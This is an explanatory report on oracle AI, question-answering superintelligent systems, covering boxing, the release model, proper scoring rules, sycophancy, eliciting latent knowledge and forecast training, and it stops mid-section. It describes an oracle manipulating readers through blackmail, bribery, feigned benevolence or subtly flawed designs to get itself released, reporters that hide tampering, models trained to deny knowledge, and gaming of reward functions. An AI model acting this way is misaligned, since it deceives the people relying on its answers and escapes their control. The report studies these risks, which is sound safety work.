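# Oracle AI: superintelligent systems that only answer questions

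## What an oracle AI is and why it was proposed

An oracle AI is a proposed AI that only answers questions. The questioner, a person or group, reads the answer and decides what to do. The proposal comes from research on superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) characterizes as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. Such a system could do enormous harm if it ran factories or computer networks in pursuit of goals that its makers had specified badly. Restricting it to answering questions looks like a way to use its intelligence without giving it control of them.

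The name goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. Bostrom later developed the idea with two colleagues at Oxford in a peer-reviewed article, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Most of the problems with oracles arise because this definition limits how the system acts but not how large the effects of its answers may be. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

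In the theory of computation, an "oracle" is an imaginary device that answers in a single step some question that an ordinary program may be unable to settle. This report does not use the word in that sense. An oracle AI is also distinct from a "box", which is a set of physical and software barriers around a system. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that people often assume an oracle is kept in a box and sometimes treat the two subjects as one. However, a builder could leave an oracle unboxed or box a system that does much more than answer questions.

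### The machine that the 2012 paper assumes

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not assume any particular method of building an AI, but they made three assumptions about the result. The oracle runs on a bounded physical machine. Its operators can easily switch it off and reset it. Its background knowledge about the world is in a separate store that the oracle can read but not alter, and the operators can detach this store.

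Each assumption helps the operators control the oracle. Because the machine is bounded, they can put walls and guards around it. A program running as many copies in several countries would not meet this condition. Resetting the machine erases whatever it has worked out about earlier questions and questioners, which prevents certain long-term plans from forming, as *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) observes. Because the oracle's knowledge is kept in a read-only store, that knowledge survives a reset, and the oracle cannot leave notes there for its next run.

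The detachable knowledge store is the weakest of these. It suits an AI that keeps its reasoning separate from its database, but today's neural networks hold facts and skills in the same parameters. Even where the separation works, withholding knowledge may achieve little. Armstrong expects a superintelligence to deduce a great deal from the questions it is asked, and says people could not tell how much they had revealed.

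### What people hoped to gain

An oracle was attractive because it would keep most of the benefit of superintelligence while leaving only one narrow channel to watch. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own. According to Katja Grace's summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Bostrom holds that each could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. Someone who wants a new kind of reactor can order a genie to build it or ask an oracle for the blueprints. With the oracle, people still have to read the plans and build the reactor, which takes time, and Grace doubts that closely supervised systems could always compete with more autonomous ones.

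If people can use an oracle's blueprints to do whatever a genie can do, then following those blueprints carelessly can be as dangerous as releasing the genie. The safety of using an oracle therefore depends on what people do between receiving an answer and acting on it.

Armstrong gives three reasons in a companion paper for pursuing oracles even if a superintelligence could talk its way out of any box. Good physical barriers would leave persuasion as the only way out, and they would deny the system a manufacturing base, which offers many other routes. Operators can also add further controls to a boxed system, such as checking a random sample of its answers.

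The last of the three reasons is that people with different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. Armstrong imagines libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each trying to build a safe autonomous AI. Each group would have to build in its own values, so the results would differ. But they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong supports this with a rough argument from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values need a long description, so he thinks a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he asks readers not to take the estimate too literally.

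Armstrong's own paper gives reasons to discount this argument. "Stay in the box" is short in English, but a programmer writing it as a rule would have to define the oracle (does it include exact copies, or slightly modified ones?), define the box, and specify why waste heat may leave it but a laser beam may not. Armstrong later concedes that designing a fully safe set of goals for an oracle is "not much simpler" than doing so for an AI in general. Accurate answers are also hard to reward, because someone must first define accuracy. Oracles still have a more modest advantage, which is that people who disagree about values could agree on what they want from an oracle, even if none of them yet knows how to specify it.

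### Agents, rewards and episodes

Arguments about whether an oracle would behave well use a few terms from machine learning. An agent is a system that chooses among actions based on their expected effects. A reward is a number that measures how well things went, and a reward-maximizing agent picks the action it expects to make that number largest. A loss is a number to be minimized, such as the size of a forecasting error. The grader is the person or automatic procedure that converts an answer into a reward or a loss. An episode is one run of the oracle, from the question to the final reward, after which the operators reset it or shut it down.

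A reward-maximizing oracle is usually unsure what will happen, so it chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it is asked whether a dam will hold through the spring, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the oracle estimates a 70 percent chance that the dam will hold, then "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and "no" has an expected reward of 0.3, so the oracle says "yes".

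In practice, developers use rewards and losses to adjust a system during training. The trained system might pursue the reward or something else that fit the training equally well, and the question of which it pursues is called inner alignment. The oracle in the model below maximizes reward by assumption, so this question does not arise.

### The release model

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reduced the danger to a very small decision problem. They used a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent whose actions move it from one state to another. The oracle begins in a start state, just after a human has asked it a question. It then chooses one output from the list

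{*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}.

Most outputs take the oracle to the end state and earn an ordinary reward. At least one output, *e*, leads to its release and earns the maximum possible reward, so *R*(*e*) > *R*(*o*ᵢ) for every *i*. An oracle that understands its situation and maximizes reward therefore chooses *e*.

This reasoning no longer involves the question the human asked. The correct answer may well be on the list, and the grader may give it a high reward, but the oracle will not choose it as long as release brings a higher one. Training the oracle to be more accurate does not help, because the oracle in the model already knows the right answer.

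*e* would not have to look like an escape attempt either. The paper's examples include blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence, and answers that subtly affect the world and lead to release only much later. *e* could also be the design of a useful machine with a hidden flaw, which a reader watching for pleas and threats could miss.

This model is deliberately pessimistic. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody knows how powerful AI systems will become, how best to model them, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions questioners will take. Instead of guessing, they treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and assume that a releasing output exists, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. Passing this test is evidence in a design's favour, but a design that fails might still do no harm in practice if the real system is less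 capable or its readers are harder to fool. The model can therefore be used to screen designs, but not to estimate how likely an escape is.

The model also makes pessimistic assumptions about only some risks. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the physical box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The only disaster they model is the oracle's release, which leaves out honest mistakes, true answers that help someone make a weapon, and questioners with bad intentions.

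### Which assumptions a critic may reject

The most important assumption is that the oracle is an agent. According to Grace, Bostrom left open whether an oracle would be a rational agent that can act only by answering or a tool with no goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, thought the idea of a tool without goals was an illusion. He reasoned that a system that answers very hard questions has to decide what to investigate, how to summarize what it finds, and which of countless possible replies to give. In his view, these decisions are a search for a narrow target, and such a search amounts to having goals. He argued that people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless.

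In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that skews its predictions to influence events. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence once it exists. They propose instead to train a predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. Their central requirement is that training fits the predictor to a fixed body of data and is never affected by the consequences of releasing a prediction. Training would then never reward an output for getting the system released.

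Yudkowsky's argument does not refute this. It shows that a good answerer must select among answers, but leaves open whether it also selects among the effects those answers have on the world once somebody reads them, as the release model requires. However, Bengio and colleagues have not shown that anyone can build their predictor. Their safety proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, and they specify one essential component, the conversion of raw text into carefully labelled statements, only as a list of requirements. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, raises a problem that remains even for a system with no goals of its own. When people act on a forecast, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the event, and several different forecasts may each come true if announced, so the system needs some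 way to choose between them.

A critic can also deny that *e* is on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite informal role-plays in which a person playing the oracle talked their way out, and they count news aggregators that feed users' existing opinions as very weak manipulative oracles. Neither example shows that some message would work on a careful reader. The denial is most plausible when the list is short, because a system that can say only "yes" or "no" has little room for persuasion. One of the paper's two remedies relies on this.

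The other remedy challenges the claim that release brings the highest reward, by giving the oracle no reward for any answer that people read. Even without this remedy, the size of the reward for release matters more than the basic model suggests. Armstrong and O'Rourke leave out the possibility that an attempt at release fails. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt works, and let a correct answer earn 1 and a failed attempt earn 0. If release earns 10, the attempt has an expected reward of 10*p*, so the oracle prefers it whenever *p* is above one in ten. If release earns 1,000, a chance slightly better than one in a thousand is enough. If release earns only slightly more than 1, the oracle would need to be nearly certain of success. A critic who expects the reward for release to be modest, and readers to be alert enough to make success unlikely, can accept the rest of the model and still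 expect honest answers most of the time.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) doubts that an oracle could remain the only one, isolated in its box, because building it would be evidence that others can exist. If so, one group's precautions protect the world only to the extent that other groups take similar precautions.

Anyone who still wants to build an oracle must define what counts as a correct answer, find a way to train on questions whose answers become known late or never, and ask whether rewarding accuracy would itself give the system a reason to seek resources and influence. They must also decide which answers to reward, how much the oracle may say, what proof it must give with each answer, and which questions to forbid. People have to read the answers without being manipulated, handle true answers that are dangerous, and decide who may ask questions. They must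 also decide whether to use the oracle to design a safer successor, and work out how much they can learn about these problems from the language model assistants already in use.

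## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

An instruction to answer truthfully leaves an oracle with too many acceptable answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom illustrated this in 2012 with a question about an election. The oracle could answer with a list of atoms and their positions after the vote. The list would be true and would contain the result, but no reader could find it there. Although the questioner wanted a name, the list would also satisfy the instruction.

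Deciding what counts as correct is still difficult when the oracle can only answer "yes" or "no", because a question can be loaded. If someone asks whether a minister has stopped taking bribes, and the minister never took any, both answers mislead. The oracle needs another option, such as "undetermined". But a very strict oracle would answer "undetermined" to nearly everything, since almost every ordinary sentence contains a vague word or has a borderline case. People deal with this by guessing what the speaker wants to know, but nobody has written down rules for doing so.

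The 2012 paper also considers letting the oracle answer in any form and having a separate AI, an interpreter, turn the output into something people can use. The paper rejects this idea because the interpreter would need its own definition of an accurate and useful answer, which is what the oracle's builders lacked.

Designers therefore have to reward the oracle for something a grader can compute rather than for truth itself. The main candidates are a score for stated probabilities, a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and the approval of a human judge. A reward-maximizing oracle behaves differently under each.

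### Scoring stated probabilities

A grader can avoid most of the ambiguity by asking for a number. Let *F* be the quantity in question, such as a company's share price in three months, and let *o* be the number the oracle reports. For a yes-or-no question, *F* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no, so its expectation, E(*F*), equals the probability of yes.

A proper scoring rule is a reward *S*(*F*, *o*) whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports E(*F*). *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013) calls the rule strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected reward.

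Some natural-looking rewards encourage an oracle to misreport its confidence. Suppose an oracle thinks a dam has a 70 percent chance of holding, and it loses points equal to the distance between its report and the outcome, which is 1 if the dam holds and 0 if it fails. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.3, so the oracle claims a certainty it does not have. If the grader squares the distance, the oracle does best by reporting 0.7, which has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a report of 1 still has an expected loss of 0.3.

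Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for such rules. Take any differentiable function *g* that is strictly convex, which means that each tangent line touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Then

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

is a proper scoring rule. The proof takes two lines. Write *m* for E(*F*):

E[*S*(*F*, *o*)] = *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), because *F* appears only once and only to the first power;

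*g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*)*g*′(*o*) ≤ *g*(*m*), with equality only when *o* = *m*, because the left side is the height at *m* of the tangent drawn at *o*.

Setting *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives squared error, because the formula becomes *o*² + 2*o*(*F* − *o*) = *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². The oracle's report does not change *F*², so the oracle maximizes its score by minimizing the squared error, (*F* − *o*)². The proof assumes that the report does not influence *F*, but it can when people read a forecast and act on it.

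For questions with a discrete set of outcomes, every proper scoring rule that meets some mild conditions comes from a function of this kind. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces this result to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing *g*, which determines how heavily each mistake is penalized. Suppose the true chance of a reactor accident is 1 percent and the oracle reports 0.01 percent. Under squared error, this lowers the expected score by about 0.0001, as does reporting 50 percent when the true chance is 51 percent. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the oracle gave to what actually happened, penalizes the reactor mistake about 180 times as heavily as the other one. An oracle that already knew the probabilities would report them honestly under either rule, but the choice matters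 during training, when the system still makes errors and the rule determines which ones training corrects most strongly.

Proper scoring suits forecasts and measurements that the grader can eventually look up. It rules out the list of atoms, because the questioner fixes the form of the answer in advance. Someone still has to define the quantity, for instance as the candidate's share of the vote in the official count. Questions need other methods if their outcomes arrive late or not at all.

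### Marking answers right or wrong

The answer to many questions is a name, a date or the solution to a problem, and the simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This works badly when the oracle is unsure. At 30 percent confidence, a guess has an expected reward of 0.3 and "I don't know" gets 0, so the oracle would guess, as it would even at 1 percent confidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They argue that this is one reason language models keep stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Their later version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for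 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

A penalty for errors can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. A guess at 30 percent confidence then has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the oracle does better to abstain. In general, a guess with confidence *p* under a penalty *L* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The oracle should therefore answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure if the penalty is 3, or more than 90 percent sure if it is 9. The designer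 can set the penalty according to the harm that a wrong answer would do.

Kalai and colleagues stated the marking scheme in their prompts to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. An oracle cannot use the threshold well unless it can also estimate well how likely it is to be right.

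A designer can also make the opposite mistake and reward abstention too much, which again produces an oracle that answers "undetermined" to nearly everything. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Under this reward alone, always abstaining would be the safest policy, but the trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on only 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent, though it got somewhat fewer questions right overall. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values could cut errors without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

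Marking with a penalty suits questions that have an answer key or can be checked mechanically, such as those about historical facts or mathematical problems with a known solution.

### Asking for an answer and a confidence

A fixed threshold discards information, because an oracle that is 76 percent sure gives the same reply as one that is 99 percent sure. The oracle can instead give its best answer together with a confidence *q*. Let *F* now be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models on a reward that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out as

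*F* − (*q* − *F*)².

Since *F* is either 0 or 1, *F*² equals *F*, and the reward simplifies to 2*qF* − *q*². This is the formula from Armstrong and O'Rourke with *g*(*q*) = *q*². If an oracle has a probability *p* of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is *p*². It therefore does best by choosing the answer it considers most likely and stating its true confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same expression, 2*qF* − *q*², from penalties for errors. It averages the reward over all confidence thresholds from 0 to 1, weighting each equally. Training on this reward thus prepares the oracle for questioners with any degree of caution, and each questioner can disregard answers whose stated confidence is too low for their purpose.

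The two parts of the reward need careful weighting. If a designer replaces the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, an honest answer at 30 percent confidence has an expected reward of about 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The oracle then gets more reward for the deliberately wrong answer than for its best guess whenever its confidence in that guess is below about 65 percent.

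*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes this exploit to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit. However, a bounded penalty can fail too. If the designer triples the squared penalty, an honest answer with 30 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.33. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition that *g* must be increasing excludes both cases, because it ensures that a more likely answer always has a higher expected score. Ignoring this condition has consequences, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models gaming some combined rewards of this type on practical datasets.

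### Approval by a human judge

Questions that ask for an explanation, a plan or advice often have neither an answer key nor a measurable outcome. A person can still judge which of two answers is better, and developers train language model assistants on many such comparisons. This training rewards answers that look right to the judge, so a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one if the judge cannot tell them apart. If the judge likes to have an opinion confirmed, agreeing with them gets more reward than correcting them, and the system learns sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

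Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on comparisons makes a model more sycophantic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward *r* to the judges' choices, then trains the model to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. In the idealized version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where β measures how strongly training favours reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is small, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if answers that agree with it have a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

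Suppose a model endorses a questioner's mistake 20 percent of the time, and every endorsement earns one point more than every correction. The share of endorsements rises to about 40 percent with β = 1 and about 65 percent with β = 2. A model that was already almost certain to correct the mistake would change very little.

How strongly judges favour agreeable answers depends on who they are and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest when the questioner was right and agreement was therefore appropriate. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of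 an open website vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. A designer can therefore reduce the bias by choosing and instructing the judges carefully.

Better judges would not remove all sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The finding is compatible with the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, which gives the direction in which a biased reward pushes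 a model but not how much of its sycophancy comes from that reward. An oracle that learns from human text could become sycophantic before any judge sees its answers.

### What the oracle knows and what the judge would believe

Even a judge who dislikes flattery cannot reward knowledge that the judge lacks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose result looks good to people. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is getting the AI to report the tampering when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

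The obvious method is to add a component called a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. In the simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and receive the same rewards. Their answers differ only when tampering is too well hidden for people to notice, which is when the questioner most needs the truth.

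If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores better than an honest reporter because it reproduces their mistakes, so collecting more approval from the same judges does not help. Other remedies have met counterexamples. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that defeats this by using the internal state to choose randomly among stories a person would find believable.

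Researchers have since tried to recover unreported knowledge from real models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. In one case, a model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques for exposing the secret supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. *MechELK* (2026) searches the model's internal representations instead, and claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives the model a second persona, which has access to the same internal states and is trained to report on them.

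These experiments support the premise that a model can hold information that its answers leave out. They are weaker evidence that anyone can get a direct translator. Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets themselves, and *MechELK* counts a model's wrong outputs, which requires already knowing the right ones. In the vault, no person knows the right answer, and a technique that performs well on cases people can check might still be recovering what a person would believe.

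*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses this gap more directly. It trains a model under several levels of oversight, tells the model which level applies, and then asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model never sees an ideal evaluator during training, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly from the levels it was trained on. The model might instead learn to imitate a somewhat more careful human.

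Approval therefore works best for questions where people can recognize a good answer even if they could not have produced it, such as a request for a clearer explanation of a known result. It works least well for questions on which the oracle knows much more than the judge, which are the main reason to build a superintelligent oracle.

### Dividing a question between objectives

Parts of a single request often call for different objectives. Suppose a hospital asks which of two treatments to adopt. The oracle can forecast the survival rate under each, and the hospital can score those forecasts with a proper scoring rule if it gives both treatments to comparable patients. The oracle can also identify the gene involved, and a laboratory test can check that answer, with a penalty for errors. Only a human judge can say whether the oracle's explanation is clear. The judge's approval should not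 count as evidence that the explanation is true, and the hospital would have reason to rely more on the forecasts, because they can be checked against patients' outcomes.

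## Training on questions that are settled late or never

A hospital can score a survival forecast after a few years, but many of the questions that would justify building a superintelligent oracle take much longer to settle or are never settled. A government may want to know whether a pension reform will reduce poverty over thirty years. A physicist may ask whether a theory is true when nobody can afford the experiment that would test it. An economist may ask what would have happened if a central bank had raised interest rates a year earlier, which nobody can observe.

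Training an oracle requires many graded answers. Recent experiments in training language models to forecast used between about 1,000 and 110,000 questions. If each grade took thirty years to arrive, the oracle could not learn from any of them until then. Its designers therefore need a substitute grade that they can compute soon and that would usually be higher for a more accurate oracle.

### Past questions with hidden answers

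A designer can use questions about the past, a method called backtesting. The designer picks a date, gives the oracle only information from before it, asks about something that happened afterwards, and scores the answer at once. This works only if the oracle has no access to later information.

A language model's training text usually includes a lot of information from after the date of a past question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training text runs into 2024 may recall the answer instead of predicting it. Rewarding the model for that answer trains recall, which doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

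Information also leaks in less obvious ways, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed. Suppose a designer in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the year of the test can deduce that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Timing of this kind gave away the answers to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10 percent in another. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about US politics, apparently because the engine ranked old pages using associations that formed in 2021.

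Telling a model to ignore later events does not work well. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge which of their facts come from after the question's date. *TEMPO* (2026) trained models to reason only from earlier facts, which reduced leakage from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent. A designer can avoid the model's own memory by asking only about events after its release, but those questions can cover only the short period since then. A superintelligent oracle would make filtering harder, since it could infer an outcome from traces that no filter was built to catch.

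Training on past questions improves forecasts, though the trained models are still less accurate than human crowds. Researchers usually compare them with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 questions from the market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. They showed it each question once, in date order, because repetition taught it the outcomes. Always answering 50 percent gives a squared error of 0.25. On 1,265 later questions, the original model had an average squared error of 0.215, the averaged forecasts from seven runs of the trained model had 0.190, and Polymarket's prices at the same moments had 0.151.

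In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 questions, letting it search for its own evidence behind filters that removed later information. They tested it on 265 questions that were still uncertain, with market prices between 10 and 90 percent. The paper emphasizes that the trained model's error of 0.254 was slightly lower than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. However, the market's error was 0.189, and always answering 50 percent would have beaten both models.

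*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting startup Mantic, reports a stronger result. Training on about 10,000 questions raised a model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. But the training questions ran to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of that year. Paleka and colleagues warn about testing a model on events earlier than some in its training data, because learning who won an election also reveals who won the primary. Some of Mantic's improvement may have come from similar hints in the later training questions.

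### When training distorts an honest score

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but the training procedure can undo this incentive. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common procedure, the model answers the same question several times. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives how this division affects a forecast.

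Suppose a dam has a 70 percent chance of holding, and the model's answers lie close to 0.7. Under squared error, the spread of the rewards is proportional to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the dam holds and to 0.7 if it fails. Dividing by these spreads changes the weights of the two outcomes from 0.7 and 0.3 to

0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43.

Training now pulls the forecast towards 2.33/(2.33 + 0.43) ≈ 0.84 instead of 0.7. As the forecast rises, the same calculation gives an even higher target, so the model drifts towards certainty.

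Turtel and colleagues observed this effect. With the division, 39.3 percent of their model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent without it. Designers can fix the problem by leaving out the division, but only if they know it is there. Ye and colleagues found that the division barely changed how often the model's most likely outcome was correct, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

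### Long questions from history

Questions about past events can test predictions made decades ahead if the model's knowledge stops early enough. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. A designer could ask such a model about 1960 and grade the answer the same day. So far, talkie's makers have measured how surprising short descriptions of later events are to the model. They found that surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off (quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*).

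This is the closest thing to a direct grade for a thirty-year forecast. Its main weakness is that there is only one history to train on. The answers to a thousand questions about 1960 nearly all depend on the same world war and the same recovery, so a model learns far less from them than it would from a thousand independent questions. A model that learned to expect a world war in every thirty-year period would do well on them.

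### Short questions as practice for long ones

A designer can also train the oracle on questions that are settled within weeks and hope that the skill carries over. AI systems are now very good at these questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared several systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

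The claim of parity is weaker than the cup result. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated statistically since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this. The company has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

Neither result is much evidence about forecasting decades ahead. The cup's questions resolve within four months. Hindustan Times also cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Greater skill therefore let them forecast about five times as far ahead, but still less than a year.

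Training a model to forecast the same event at several dates seems to improve its longer-range forecasts. Ye and colleagues trained one model this way and another to forecast each event at a single date before it resolved. The first model's error was lower by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days of resolution. Even the longest of these ranges is much shorter than thirty years.

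Short-term accuracy may also fail to test the beliefs behind a long-term forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who had forecast long-term risks to humanity. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Their near-term records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts where the two disagree about the distant future.

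Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over between subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, possibly because they start from historical frequencies, which works well in most fields but badly in this one. An oracle trained mainly on elections and commodity prices could learn the same habit.

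It is also hard to train an oracle on questions about what would have happened otherwise. A designer can score the forecast "if this party wins, the economy will be weak next year" whenever the party wins. But a weak economy may be the reason it won, so the outcome does not show what its victory caused. Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to avoid this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which gives them as many correct answers to causal questions as they want. The oracle would then have to apply what it learned in the game to a real economy.

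### Checking answers against each other

A designer can detect some of an oracle's mistakes without knowing the outcome, because probabilities must obey certain rules. For example, the probabilities that a pension reform will succeed and that it will fail must add up to 1. If the oracle answers 0.7 when asked about success and 0.5 when asked separately about failure, the sum is 1.2, and the designer can immediately penalize the squared excess, 0.2² = 0.04.

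Removing this inconsistency improves the forecast whatever happens. Lower both answers by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, and add up the squared errors:

- If the reform succeeds, the total falls from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.
- If it fails, the total falls from 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

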